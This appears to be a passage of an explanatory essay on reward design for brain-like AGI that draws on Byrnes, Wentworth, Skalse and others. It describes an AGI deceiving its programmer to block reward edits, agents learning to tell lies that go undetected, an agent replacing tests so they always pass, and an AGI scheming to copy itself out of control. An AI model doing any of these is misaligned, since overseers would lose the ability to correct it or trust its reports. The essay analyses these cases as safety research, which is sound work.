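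Suppose an agent walks from a starting point to a halfway mark and then to a coin worth 1. Let γ be 0.9, and give the halfway mark a potential of 2 and the other places 0. The step to the halfway mark now earns an extra 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the step from there to the coin earns 2 less than before. That loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which cancels the bonus. Walking back to the start also loses 2, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth. Designers can use shaping to give a slow learner reward earlier.

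Someone who read the shaped code would see a reward of 1.8 for getting halfway and a penalty of 1 for reaching the coin. The code seems to discourage reaching the coin, yet it has the same optimal behaviour as the original. So even the best behaviour under a reward function can be hard to see from the code. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that is still learning, or one that has given the credit to the wrong feature.

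Other ambiguities become harmful when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues describe a change to the reward function that keeps the expected reward of every action the same but can assign any reward to events that cannot happen in the environment. In CoinRun's training levels, reaching the end and finding no coin there was such an event, so the reward for it made no difference until the researchers moved the coin.

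Langosco and colleagues compare their results to this problem. The comparison is loose, because a value function learns to predict reward rather than to reconstruct the reward code. But both kinds of learner have the same limit. If two explanations fit everything that has happened so far, only the learner's built-in tendencies can determine which one it adopts, and the programmer can't read those tendencies in the reward function.

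### Editing the reward afterwards

A programmer may not need to predict the agent's values if an edit can correct them. Suppose the coin is back in its old place, the toy agent has settled on weights of 0.5 for the coin and 0.5 for the wall, and the programmer changes the reward to 0. On the next visit the error is 0 − 1 = −1, so each weight falls to 0.4 and their sum falls to 0.8. The sum shrinks by a fifth with each visit, and after ten visits it is about 0.11.

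The value falls only when the agent visits the coin. If the agent spent a month elsewhere, it would come back as attracted to the coin as before. An edit in the other direction might never take effect. Suppose the coin used to give a painful shock, and the agent learned to value it at −1. The programmer then removes the shock and sets the coin's reward to 1. The agent still avoids the coin, so the value it learned stays at −1.

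In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats to expect a very unpleasant taste. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

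After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain signals of a severe salt shortage, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the levers came out again, without any salt. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it within seconds. Their behaviour toward the other levers hardly changed. Some days later, once their sodium levels had recovered, they partly went back to avoiding the salt lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

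Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats' new desire did not come from previously learned value, contrary to the temporal-difference rule, because all their experience of the lever had been bad. They describe the change with a model from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009). The model adds log κ to a cue's learned value, where κ represents the current state of the body. Normally κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If the learned value is −1 and κ rises to about 7.4, log κ is 2 and the cue is worth +1. But the rats didn't become keener on every lever, so the brain must have kept some record of which lever went with salt.

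### Why one number is not enough

Suppose a rat has learned to dread one lever that predicts salt and another that predicts an electric shock, and its value function assigns −1 to each. If the steering subsystem received only that number, it could not raise the rating of the salt lever without also raising the rating of the shock lever. If it receives separate predictions of salt and pain, a fixed rule can make salt good when the rat is short of salt and leave pain bad, without the predictors having to learn anything new.

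Byrnes gives this explanation of the experiment in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). He admits that the rats' value function may instead have learned a general rule about salt, since the rats may have been slightly short of salt at times while growing up and their ordinary food may have tasted slightly salty. He considers this less likely, but worth checking.

An engineer could build an AGI with a separate predictor for each drive and let the reward code decide how much each one counts. In the coin game, the agent's rating of a place would become

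V = c × (0.5 × coin + 0.5 × wall)

where the part in brackets is the learned prediction of coin reward, and c is a number in the code. If the programmer changes c from 1 to 0, the agent loses interest in coins at its next decision, without any further visits. If c becomes −1, the agent avoids them. But no value of c makes the agent want the coin and ignore the wall. The programmer gains immediate control over how much the prediction counts, and none over what the prediction has latched on to.

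The salt experiment is also limited as a model for editing code. The researchers' injections triggered a rule for salt shortage that evolution had already given the rats, along with the means to detect salt, so the experiment didn't test adding a new rule. A programmer who wanted to add a rule about something that no existing predictor tracked would have to train a predictor first.

Even a change in an innate need doesn't always immediately change what an animal seeks. Byrnes describes experiments in which Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The thirsty rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever.

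Byrnes suspects that the main difference is timing. The salt arrived as the lever went back into the wall, whereas a rat that wanted sugar water had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He proposes that specific predictions, such as "salt is coming", fade quickly as the outcome gets further away, while the general prediction of valence reaches much further ahead. In one of the experiments, rats that had learned to press a lever for food when hungry kept pressing it when full but seldom opened the flap it gave them access to, so only the action closer to the food responded to the change in appetite. In January 2026 he added that he had oversimplified, because some specific predictions in people seem to reach further than this account allows.

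An earlier salt experiment by Dickinson and a colleague complicates matters. Their rats had to press a lever and then walk to a drink, and they pressed more when short of salt, without any chance to relearn. But rats pressed just as much if the lever had given them plain water and the salt water had come without pressing. Byrnes suggests that being in the cage reminded them of salt and made them generally keen to do something. If so, the new need made the rats more active without directing them to the action that would get them salt.

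An AGI would need to act on plans that take weeks, so these time limits matter. Engineers might build specific predictors that reach further ahead than a rat's, since they don't have to copy every feature of the brain. But predictions about the distant future are more likely to involve situations the agent has never seen, where learned predictors are least reliable.

### An agent that does not want the edit

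The CoinRun agent didn't model its programmer, so it couldn't anticipate edits to its reward code. An AGI with a good world-model would know about the programmer and could include future edits in its plans.

Byrnes imagines an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer opening her laptop. It considers letting her reprogram it. Its world-model predicts that it would then stop working on cancer, so its value function gives the thought a low rating and the thought fades. Next it considers tricking her into leaving it alone. That would lead to more work on cancer, so the thought gets a high rating and the AGI acts on it. The AGI doesn't need any drive for self-preservation to resist the edit, because it judges the edit by its current values, even though it would be content with its new values afterward.

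An AGI might understand exactly what its designers meant to reward and still not want to be corrected. Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created humanity and mistakenly left out a gene that would have made us want to eat our children. They offer to insert it. We would understand their intentions perfectly and still fight them off.

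An agent could also protect its values without touching the reward code. The toy agent's values change only when it makes a visit, so a cleverer agent could avoid experiences that it expected to change its values. Byrnes thinks an AGI could probably also manipulate credit assignment by choosing what to think about when a reward arrives. LeCun's proposal for a hard-wired cost module that nobody can alter would protect the code from tampering, but it wouldn't prevent either of these strategies, and it would stop the programmer from correcting the code.

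This is an argument about how a competent planner would behave, and nobody has tested it on a brain-like AGI. It applies most clearly to an agent with strong consequentialist preferences. An agent that cared about how it treated people along the way might refuse to deceive its programmer even if deception would help cure cancer. People do sometimes choose to change, and ask teachers, friends or therapists to help. The argument also applies to good values. Byrnes thinks an AGI that wanted to obey the law would probably want to keep that desire, because its most obvious result is that the AGI obeys the law.

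The danger is therefore greatest if an agent becomes capable while its values are still wrong, because the programmer could no longer rely on the usual method of switching it off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes concludes that developers would have to manage a "terrifying handoff" between two reasons for thinking the system is safe. Early in training, its values are close to random, but it isn't competent enough to interfere with the process that changes them. Later it is competent enough, so safety depends on it understanding and endorsing that process. He leaves out making interference impossible even for a highly intelligent agent, because he doesn't consider it realistic.

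The toy example suggests how the handoff could go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose developers reward a young AGI whenever it accepts a correction. It might learn to value human correction, or only to accept correction when resistance would fail. While it is weak, resistance always fails, so both values fit every reward it has received, just as the coin and the wall did in CoinRun. The researchers could tell those two apart by moving the coin. The developers would need situations in which the AGI believed it could resist successfully. If that belief were true and the AGI did resist, they could lose the ability to correct it.

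## How can reward code refer to things the agent has yet to learn?

In CoinRun, the game program records the coin's location and the reward code looks it up, so the reward code doesn't have to recognise a coin. A few facts about the real world are almost as easy to check. If a robot had a chemical sensor in its mouth, one line of code could reward it for sugar. But no sensor detects that people are flourishing. A capable AGI would learn a concept of flourishing, because it would need one to understand what people say, but the programmer has to write the reward code before the AGI has learned it.

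Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. The symbols are the concepts in the learned world-model, and grounding a symbol means connecting it to the right innate reaction. Byrnes (2022), in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics seems to imply that the listener is stupid. Byrnes thinks the remark stings because people have an innate drive to be liked and admired. But the listener's concepts of Rita, politics and insinuation all formed during his lifetime, so his genes couldn't have wired the neurons for those concepts to the drive. To learn the connection, his brain would need a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, and some circuit would have to produce that signal without understanding the remark.

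### How a gosling finds its mother

Byrnes uses imprinting in geese to show how a brain could ground a concept that it has yet to learn. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling imprints on a conspicuous object and then follows it around. The object is nearly always its mother, but goslings separated from their mothers have imprinted on other animals, boots and boxes.

In his sketch, the optic tectum, a bird's version of the superior colliculus, contains a crude innate detector for things that might be a mother. When the detector fires during those few hours, the steering subsystem sends a training signal to one thought assessor, which adjusts its connections to produce a high output for whatever the gosling is seeing. After the critical period, the training stops permanently, and the assessor fires in proportion to how well the scene matches what it learned.

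The genes specify where the assessor's output goes, though not what the mother looks like, so the steering subsystem can reward the gosling whenever that output is high. The assessor's inputs include the gosling's thoughts as well as its current view, so the assessor can also make a plan to get closer to the mother attractive. An engineer could copy this arrangement by writing reward code that refers to the output of a particular assessor, which exists from the start. A detector would then supply the examples that give the output its meaning.

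Byrnes also describes how a crude detector could produce a reaction to one specific person. Many small children are afraid of adults they don't know. He supposes that a brainstem circuit detects a nearby adult by sight, sound and smell, and triggers fear unless the thought assessors predict comfort or safety. When a child first meets a babysitter, the assessors don't predict either, so the child is scared and the assessors learn to predict fear. If the babysitter stays and plays and nothing bad happens, the fear fades and the assessors learn to predict comfort or safety. The next time the babysitter comes, the circuit doesn't trigger fear, even though it contains no rule about babysitters.

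### Why the reward itself has to generalize

An animal should avoid a big spider whether it sees the spider or just knows that it is under the bed. Genes can build a detector for the visible spider. The animal can't sense the hidden one, but the thought of it shares many concepts with the thought of a visible spider. Byrnes uses this case to argue that some generalization has to happen before the reward signal, or "upstream" of it.

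Suppose the reward code gives −1 when a detector sees a spider and 0 otherwise. The agent estimates value as the toy agent did in the coin game:

V = w_spider × spider + w_seen × seen

Here "spider" is 1 if the agent believes a spider is nearby, and "seen" is 1 if it is looking at one. The weights start at 0, and after many sightings each settles at −0.5. When the agent closes its eyes, it still believes a spider is nearby, so V is −0.5 and the situation still seems bad. But the detector no longer fires and the reward is 0, so the error is +0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, w_spider rises to −0.45. If the agent keeps meeting both visible and hidden spiders, w_spider approaches 0 and w_seen approaches −1. The agent learns that hidden spiders don't matter and that it can deal with a visible one by closing its eyes.

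The value function generalized from visible spiders to hidden ones, but further learning removed the generalization because the reward code didn't penalize hidden spiders. Byrnes proposes putting a thought assessor between the detector and the reward. The detector trains the assessor, and the reward depends on the assessor's output. If the assessor has learned to give 0.5 for "spider" and 0.5 for "seen", a hidden spider now earns a reward of −0.5. The value function's estimate of −0.5 is then correct, so further learning doesn't change it.

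The assessor must not learn from hidden spiders the way the value function did, or it will come to ignore them too. Byrnes proposes that the brain's learned detector of other people updates only while the senses pick up an actual person. Taken literally, that rule seems incomplete, because an assessor trained only when a person was present could get every example right by firing all the time. The code also needs to train it on some occasions when the senses' failure to detect a person counts as good evidence that nobody is there.

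With upstream generalization, an agent can earn a reward just by thinking. Someone who realises that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment feels pleased now, though nothing new has reached her senses. Byrnes similarly explains why people care about the suffering of friends who are far away.

### What the evidence covers

The innate detectors have the best support. Besides the mouse's detector for diving birds, *Two subsystems* cites Morton and Johnson (1991) as evidence that the human brainstem directs a newborn's attention to faces, and says something similar seems true of speech. Byrnes also says experiments in rodents have clearly shown that groups of neurons in and near the hypothalamus can coordinate innate social behaviour. Attention to faces soon after birth is good evidence for a detector, since a newborn has had little chance to learn about faces, but it doesn't show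 whether the detector trains a predictor or whether that predictor produces reward.

Imprinting fits the rest of the account better. The boots and boxes suggest that the gosling's detector is crude, but the gosling later attaches to one particular object. A different circuit might produce the same behaviour, though. Byrnes is fairly confident that his sketch is plausible, but says he hasn't read the literature deeply enough to know if it is correct. He is less committed to his account of strangers. The rats' approach to the salt lever is independent evidence that brains keep specific predictions separate from general value, though that experiment involved taste, which innate circuits can detect directly. None of these cases shows the whole path from a crude detector to a learned abstract concept and back to reward.

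Byrnes also thinks the method has limited precision. He doubts that evolution could have made people want social status specifically, because status is too abstract for innate circuits to pick out. He thinks these circuits produce a broader drive that leads to respect for norms, status-seeking and a wish for credit. He compares the problem to editing the code that trains an image classifier from random weights so that it ends up confused about the tyres of one model of car and nothing else. If he is right, a designer who relies on crude detectors can aim an AGI's motives only roughly and should expect some unintended ones as well.

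### Detectors and labels that engineers could build

Engineers can build much better detectors than a gosling has. They could train a conventional classifier on labelled recordings of faces, voices or smiles, and use its output to train a thought assessor in the AGI. The assessor might then learn something richer than the classifier did, just as a gosling might learn more about its mother than the tectum can detect. But it could also learn the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier fires at photographs of people, the assessor may learn to count photographs as people. The method is also limited to things that can be detected in recordings, which often excludes honesty.

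For a more abstract target, Byrnes suggests showing the AGI many YouTube videos while people label the moments when someone is flourishing, or says the words "human flourishing". An assessor trained on these labels would probably connect most strongly to the AGI's own concept of flourishing and more weakly to related ones such as happiness, love and wisdom. The programmers would then freeze the assessor and reward the AGI according to how strongly each thought activated it. Byrnes calls this method lousy, but thinks that with much more thought it has a more than zero chance of working.

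One difficulty with labelling videos is that they show other people's behaviour. Suppose the labels mark scenes in which Alice deceives Bob. The programmers want an AGI that dislikes deceiving people, but they might get one that dislikes deception by anyone, which would give it a reason to take control of human affairs to prevent deception. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem. The programmers could label the AGI's own behaviour instead, but then they would have to let it misbehave, and they could label only the lies they notice.

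Interpretability could let programmers refer to learned concepts more directly. They would record activity in the trained world-model, study when each pattern is active and what it connects to, and try to attach a human label to it. As an inexpensive approximation, Byrnes imagines adding about 30,000 thought assessors, one for each word in the dictionary. He doesn't rule out that this would add only 1% to the cost of running the AGI. He would use these assessors for monitoring and debugging, not for reward, but reward code could in principle use any label that proved reliable.

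Many of an AGI's concepts won't correspond to any word, and a label can easily get attached to a similar concept instead of the one it names. Another possibility is to match the AGI's world-model against one that people can already read, such as Cyc, a database of hundreds of thousands of human-labelled concepts. Byrnes expects the match to be fuzzy, with each model containing concepts the other lacks. But he takes some hope from the fact that computers can learn to translate between languages without paired sentences, which suggests that two bodies of knowledge can share enough structure for a program to line them up.

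### Giving a concept value directly

If programmers could find the agent's concept of flourishing, they might not need to reward anything. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) proposes editing the value function to give that concept a very high value. Byrnes says this is roughly what he would try if someone published a dangerous brain-like AGI algorithm tomorrow.

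He compares the edit to what might happen if the person you admire most told you, at an impressionable age, that the moon is the most wonderful thing there is. You might start gazing at it, collecting moon-themed trading cards and volunteering for space missions. In a simple model of this, a thought's value is a weighted average of the values of its parts:

V = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Each v is the value of one concept, and each a is the share of attention it gets. Suppose someone imagines a moon poster, with 0.5 of her attention on the moon, 0.3 on the poster and 0.2 on its white circle. If the poster has a value of 1 and the other two have 0, the thought has a value of 0.3. If the moon's value rises to 10, the thought's value rises to 5.3, although she has never had a reward for moon posters. The thought of a villain blowing up the moon also becomes unpleasant, because the moon is present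 at the start of the thought and gone at the end. Byrnes relates this loosely to the difference between successive values in the temporal-difference rule.

For an AGI, the programmers would first let it learn until it understood the phrase "human flourishing". They would look for patterns that are active when someone in a video says those words, then check them with interpretability tools. Without this check, they might give a high value to people saying the words, or to people saying them in YouTube videos. They would then set the chosen concept's value very high and perhaps set everything else to zero. The AGI would judge plans by how strongly they activate the concept.

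Byrnes chose flourishing partly because ordinary scenes can match the concept fairly well. "Coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, mainly makes him think of philosophical blog posts. A concept like "I am being helpful" has the first-person problem, because the programmers would have to identify when the AGI was being sincerely helpful and couldn't tell this from pretending.

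Setting everything else to zero would cause trouble too. The AGI could in principle recharge its battery because it worked out that this would eventually help people flourish. But a real agent can't reason through every small step, so it needs to learn to value useful habits. Some of those habits might then compete with flourishing when the AGI reflects on what it cares about. Byrnes hopes the habits will always have less value than the goal they serve, but says he doesn't know whether they will.

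The edit might not last, either. Suppose flourishing has a value of 10, and the AGI repeatedly thinks about it without getting a reward or expecting anything good to follow. With a learning rate of 0.1, the temporal-difference rule would lower the value to 9, then 8.1, and on toward zero. The programmers would have to protect that value from further learning or write code that rewards thoughts of flourishing. The second option would make the plan a way to write reward code after all.

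The edit is also hard to time, because it must come after the AGI understands flourishing but before the AGI is able and willing to resist. Byrnes hopes there will be a gap between those two stages, and that initially isolating the AGI or limiting it to passive learning would widen the gap.

*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023) ranks Byrnes's plan as one of the two most promising its author had found, because it is simple and fairly specific. It also warns that plenty could go wrong, and that a promising but untested plan can become an excuse to build more capable AI at full speed. Byrnes has become more worried about the plan. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he writes that it has "severe issues" that may or may not be solvable. He particularly dislikes how it fits with an agent that keeps learning and meeting new situations.

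### What is a concept supposed to point to?

Even with perfect interpretability tools, a programmer who asks for flourishing has a problem, because her concept of it comes from her own world-model and the AGI has a different one. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) argues that what people value depends on latent variables, which they infer but don't observe. A person sees patterns of light and infers trees, cars and other people's feelings. She wants other people, including people she will never meet, to be happy and not just look happy to her.

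Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to score them. Suppose she would give 10 to a peaceful world and −10 to one with a genocide. She can't inspect a whole world, so she has to estimate its value from the pictures. If the pictures of a world with a genocide include news reports of mass graves, she gives it −10. If they don't, she may give it 9. An AI that learns from her scores could conclude that she wants genocides to stay out of the news.

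In symbols, let Z be the hidden facts she cares about and u(Z) the value she would give them. She can report only an estimate, E[u(Z) | pictures], which is the average value she expects given the pictures she has seen. The AI should raise u(Z), but it can also raise the estimate by choosing more favorable pictures. Ranking the AI's possible actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this, because she can't foresee all of their effects. Some actions may not even fit her world-model, just as genetic engineering would not have fit that of someone living centuries ago.

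It may also be unclear what Z refers to. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are, but if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to what she wants. The AI will make bad predictions if it reasons with her world-model, but her goal may be undefined in a better one. Wentworth considers this the main conceptual barrier to alignment, except for AI that purely imitates humans, which he thinks has other problems.

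Reward code avoids some of this difficulty when its target is simple, such as sugar, because the programmer doesn't need to settle what sugar means to her. If she instead trains an assessor on videos of flourishing, she relies on the AGI to pick out the same thing she had in mind, and she assumes that such a thing exists.

### When the concept comes apart

An ontological crisis happens when an agent's understanding of the world changes so much that its goals no longer clearly refer to anything. Someone who learns that ghosts don't exist has a small one. An AGI that values human flourishing might have a larger one. Byrnes expects its concept of flourishing to be a bundle of associations between things such as health, friendship, freedom and human bodies, which go together in most of the videos but might not in a future with superintelligent octopuses or people who are part computer.

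The AGI would then have to choose between poor matches. Byrnes suggests it might prevent human society from ever changing, since change would make the match worse. It might even replace people with characters in a game like The Sims, if those were easier to fit to the concept. He also thinks such an AGI might bring about a good future, and doesn't know how to reduce his uncertainty.

A frozen assessor can also fail because the world-model keeps learning. Suppose the assessor learned to fire when pattern 579,823 was active, because that pattern stood for flourishing. A year later, the AGI may have reorganised its concepts so that the same pattern stands for prosperity or being photographed, and the assessor would still reward it. A reader of Byrnes's essay noticed a similar problem with parental love, which persists even when the child no longer looks anything like the baby the parents bonded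 with. An assessor that tracks something over years has to keep learning, and for that it needs a reliable source of corrections.

Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could detect when an AGI's concepts are breaking down. Assessors that normally give similar ratings might start to give different ones, or the AGI's rating of a plan might swing between good and bad as the AGI attends to different aspects of it. Deciding what to do next is harder. The program could make the AGI reject any plan that triggers the alarm, but an AGI that rejected nearly everything would be useless, and its developers would probably make the alarm less sensitive until the AGI did some work. The program could instead stop the AGI and ask people to rate the plan, if they had tools good enough to understand it. An AGI that wanted to ask for guidance could explain itself much better. But "asking for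 guidance" is also a learned concept, and it may break down when a supervisor is confused or the AGI asks a leading question.

### Would an AGI share our concepts anyway?

The natural abstraction hypothesis offers some hope here. It holds that many human concepts correspond to patterns in the world that very different minds would also find useful. Wentworth gives the example of trees. Even an alien could notice that the same kind of object occurs in many places, and that examining one tree gives information about others. In a discussion with Byrnes, he adds daytime as an example. Light readings at the same hour in different parts of a town are strongly correlated, so anyone who wants to predict them has a reason to form a concept of daytime.

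If flourishing is a pattern of this kind, an AGI will probably learn it without special help and should keep the concept as it learns more. Wentworth also expects the AGI's new concepts to be the kind people could understand, much as someone from a desert could understand snow on first seeing it. Programmers would still have to find which pattern in the network represents flourishing, but they would be more likely to succeed.

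The examples that best support the hypothesis, such as trees and daytime, are also the easiest. They help to predict many other things, and people mostly agree on what they are. Flourishing is harder because people disagree a great deal about what it is, and the associations it combines may be useful to predict separately. Even when the right concept is natural, a wrong one may be too. Being honest and appearing honest both predict people's behavior well, so an AGI would probably learn both, and the reward code would still have to pick out the right one.

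Byrnes raises a different objection, that an AGI will consider plans to create things that have never existed. It will need to recognise the concepts it cares about in any future those plans might produce, however strange. His example is an "em", a human mind emulated on a computer. If someone offered to make ems and he had to decide whether he cared about their welfare, he would try analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and see which thoughts about them moved him.

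Wentworth replied that the AGI doesn't need to react to ems as people do, since it only has to predict what people would decide. He expects, though not confidently, that whatever generates human values can be separated from the rest of human reasoning. Byrnes doubts this, because people seem to decide what they care about with the same thinking they use for any confusing subject. He thinks a program would need human-like drives of its own to predict such decisions reliably, and that programmers who could build such a program would already have solved most of the original problem.

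## How could the agent earn reward without doing what was meant?

Even when reward code refers to the right concept, it can respond only to the cases it detects. A penalty for lying can be applied only after a person or a program notices the lie, so the code penalises getting caught lying. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that penalising lying sounds like a good idea and penalising getting caught lying sounds like a bad one, although they are the same reward function.

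Suppose an AGI sells software and gets a reward of 1 for each sale, and a lie can win a sale that it would otherwise lose. Its supervisor catches half of its crude lies and 2% of its subtle ones, and each caught lie reduces its reward by 10. On average, a crude lie yields a reward of 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4 and a subtle lie yields 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.8. If the agent can tell the two kinds apart, its value function will move toward these averages, and the agent will learn to dislike crude lies and like subtle ones.

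A penalty of 100 would lower the expected reward for the subtle lie to −1, but the agent would still gain on average from any lie with less than a 1% chance of detection. The supervisor's mistakes would also matter more, since an agent that sometimes loses 100 for a true statement may learn to tell customers as little as possible.

AI researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of an agent that gets points when its code passes a set of tests. The agent can earn the points by replacing the tests with ones that always pass.

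### Boats and cleaning robots

In the best-known case, which Clark and Amodei described in 2016, an agent steered a boat in the racing game Coast Runners. It could score points by collecting power-ups, so it drove in circles to collect them and ignored the race. Byrnes notes in *The technical alignment problem* that a programmer can fix this by rewarding the boat for passing waypoints or by removing the power-ups. An agent that played Tetris avoided losing by pausing the game forever.

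An agent can start gaming a reward only once it becomes more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine slightly wrong reward functions for four simulated environments. Some gave the wrong weights to the right goals, such as short commutes and low emissions. Others used the wrong measure of a goal, or measured it in only part of the environment. The researchers trained agents on these rewards and scored them by the intended ones. The intended reward dropped in five of the nine cases. In four, the agents' behaviour changed suddenly as their capacity increased, so tests on smaller agents might have given little warning.

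The other four wrong reward functions did no such damage, which raises the question of when a wrong reward is safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal answer. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J is the total reward that a policy earns on average. They call a substitute, or proxy, reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

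J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives cleaning the attic a score of 1 and cleaning the other two rooms a score of 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. Rewarding the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable. The kitchen still earns no reward, but cleaning it can at most make up for one rewarded room left dirty, so the owner never prefers a plan that the proxy scores lower.

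The proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only on a random half of days, earns an average of 0.5 from both the proxy and the owner's true reward. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved a similar, more general result. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The proof uses the fact that total reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. An agent that can vary those frequencies smoothly can take one action slightly more often and another slightly less. If the weights differ between the two rewards, some change of this kind will raise one total and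 lower the other. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that do well on the proxy.

The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, a continuous range of policies, and an agent that can reach every situation. For a finite list of policies, the researchers proved that useful unhackable proxies exist, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added a minor condition missing from their proof. That paper also proves a similar result for agents that plan with a slightly wrong world-model, as a brain-like AGI would. Such an agent can prefer the worse of two plans even if its reward function is perfect.

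The definition is also very strict, because a single pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the loss is tiny and no training process would lead from one policy to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this too restrictive. Its alternative starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the agent's behaviour before training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition this way: the proxy is hackable if the policy that scores highest on it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to expect loopholes in almost any reward code for an AGI, but it does not establish how much harm they would do.

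### From missed lies to hidden aims

Byrnes argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that every behaviourist reward eventually produces an AGI that schemes. A behaviourist reward depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Examples include game scores, profits and ratings of an email. An AGI schemes if it pretends to be cooperative while secretly looking for chances to escape control or do something terrible, even if no chance ever comes.

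His argument starts from the fact that such a reward can't distinguish a sincere action from an identical insincere one. *Self-dialogue* (2025), his longer version written as a debate between an optimist and a pessimist, describes an agent rewarded for saying things it believes. Eventually it says something it is only 95% sure of, then something it is only 90% sure of, and the reward is the same, so the credit goes to the statement rather than the belief behind it. This follows almost by definition, provided that the agent tries such variations.

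He adds that supervisors will miss some violations, which seems hard to dispute. An agent has to break rules occasionally to learn what they are, and nobody will catch every case of flattery or every failure to mention something awkward.

Byrnes expects credit assignment to shift value from "follow the rules", which predicts reward most of the time, to "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them", which predicts it more reliably. The agent may not think about getting caught at all. Both sides of his debate agree that it might simply dislike the kind of cheating that leaves visible traces. The learning rule does create pressure toward the second idea, but the strength of that pressure depends on how often the agent gets away with breaking the rules. If that happens once in ten thousand decisions, the pressure may not outweigh everything else the agent has learned.

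The evasions could also be larger. An AGI that secretly copied itself onto the internet would have what Byrnes calls a "friend on the outside". The copy could buy computing power for an agent that wants to win games, or hire ghostwriters for one that wants to publish a great paper. He compares the AGI to a child who enjoys climbing a play structure and then says he would like to go to outer space, which he sincerely wants even though he can't go.

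This step has the least evidence. Nobody has trained a brain-like AGI, and most people who get away with white lies don't start wanting to launch coups. Byrnes attributes this to human drives that respond to thoughts as well as behaviour, but that is also a hypothesis. He admits that his basic case is "not airtight", because reinforcement learning doesn't always find an effective strategy.

### Would better supervision prevent it?

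One of the eight objections Byrnes answers is that developers could set traps, known as honeypots, in which the AGI seems to have a chance to escape, and penalise it for trying. He thinks they should do this as a check, but he doesn't expect it to change what the AGI wants. A prisoner who has been caught escaping several times will still leave if a riot kills the guards and the door is open. Similarly, someone who buys a bad scone learns to choose scones more carefully, but still likes good ones. These comparisons are persuasive about an agent that already wants to escape, but less so about a young one that has never had a successful escape to learn from. Byrnes's argument therefore also needs the small undetected violations to create the desire.

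Another objection is that the agent might learn the simpler rule of just being honest. Byrnes replies that existing agents can learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* also supports this reply. In the model, reasoning about how to get reward can start out very unlikely and still come to dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough. But this result follows from the model's assumptions, and observations of trained agents would have to confirm it.

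Developers could also train a reward model on many labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. Byrnes thinks this has the same weakness as the frozen network he imagined for LeCun's plan, and that penalising everything unfamiliar would stop the agent from having new ideas. A commenter suggested subtracting five times the uncertainty from each estimated score. A familiar plan with a score of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.5 would get 2.5, while a strange plan with a score of 20 and an uncertainty of 5 would get −5. The agent could then run a small, safe test to reduce the uncertainty before rejecting the strange plan. This requires the uncertainty estimates to be right in exactly the situations where the scores are wrong.

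A seemingly stronger objection is that supervision could improve along with the agent. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that the reward function should get smarter in parallel with the AI. Byrnes replied that AI assistants would never catch everything. In the comments under *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that they don't have to catch everything, as long as the agent can't systematically exploit them. He also complained that Byrnes treats the hostile AI as nearly perfect and the helpful ones as flawed.

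The software seller example supports Shah. If the supervisor caught at least 20% of even the best lies, a penalty of 10 would give every lie an average reward of −1 or less. Byrnes conceded that good assistants might stop an equally powerful AI from going too far, and he rewrote the passage. He still thinks the AI would want to escape if it were sure it could get away with it.

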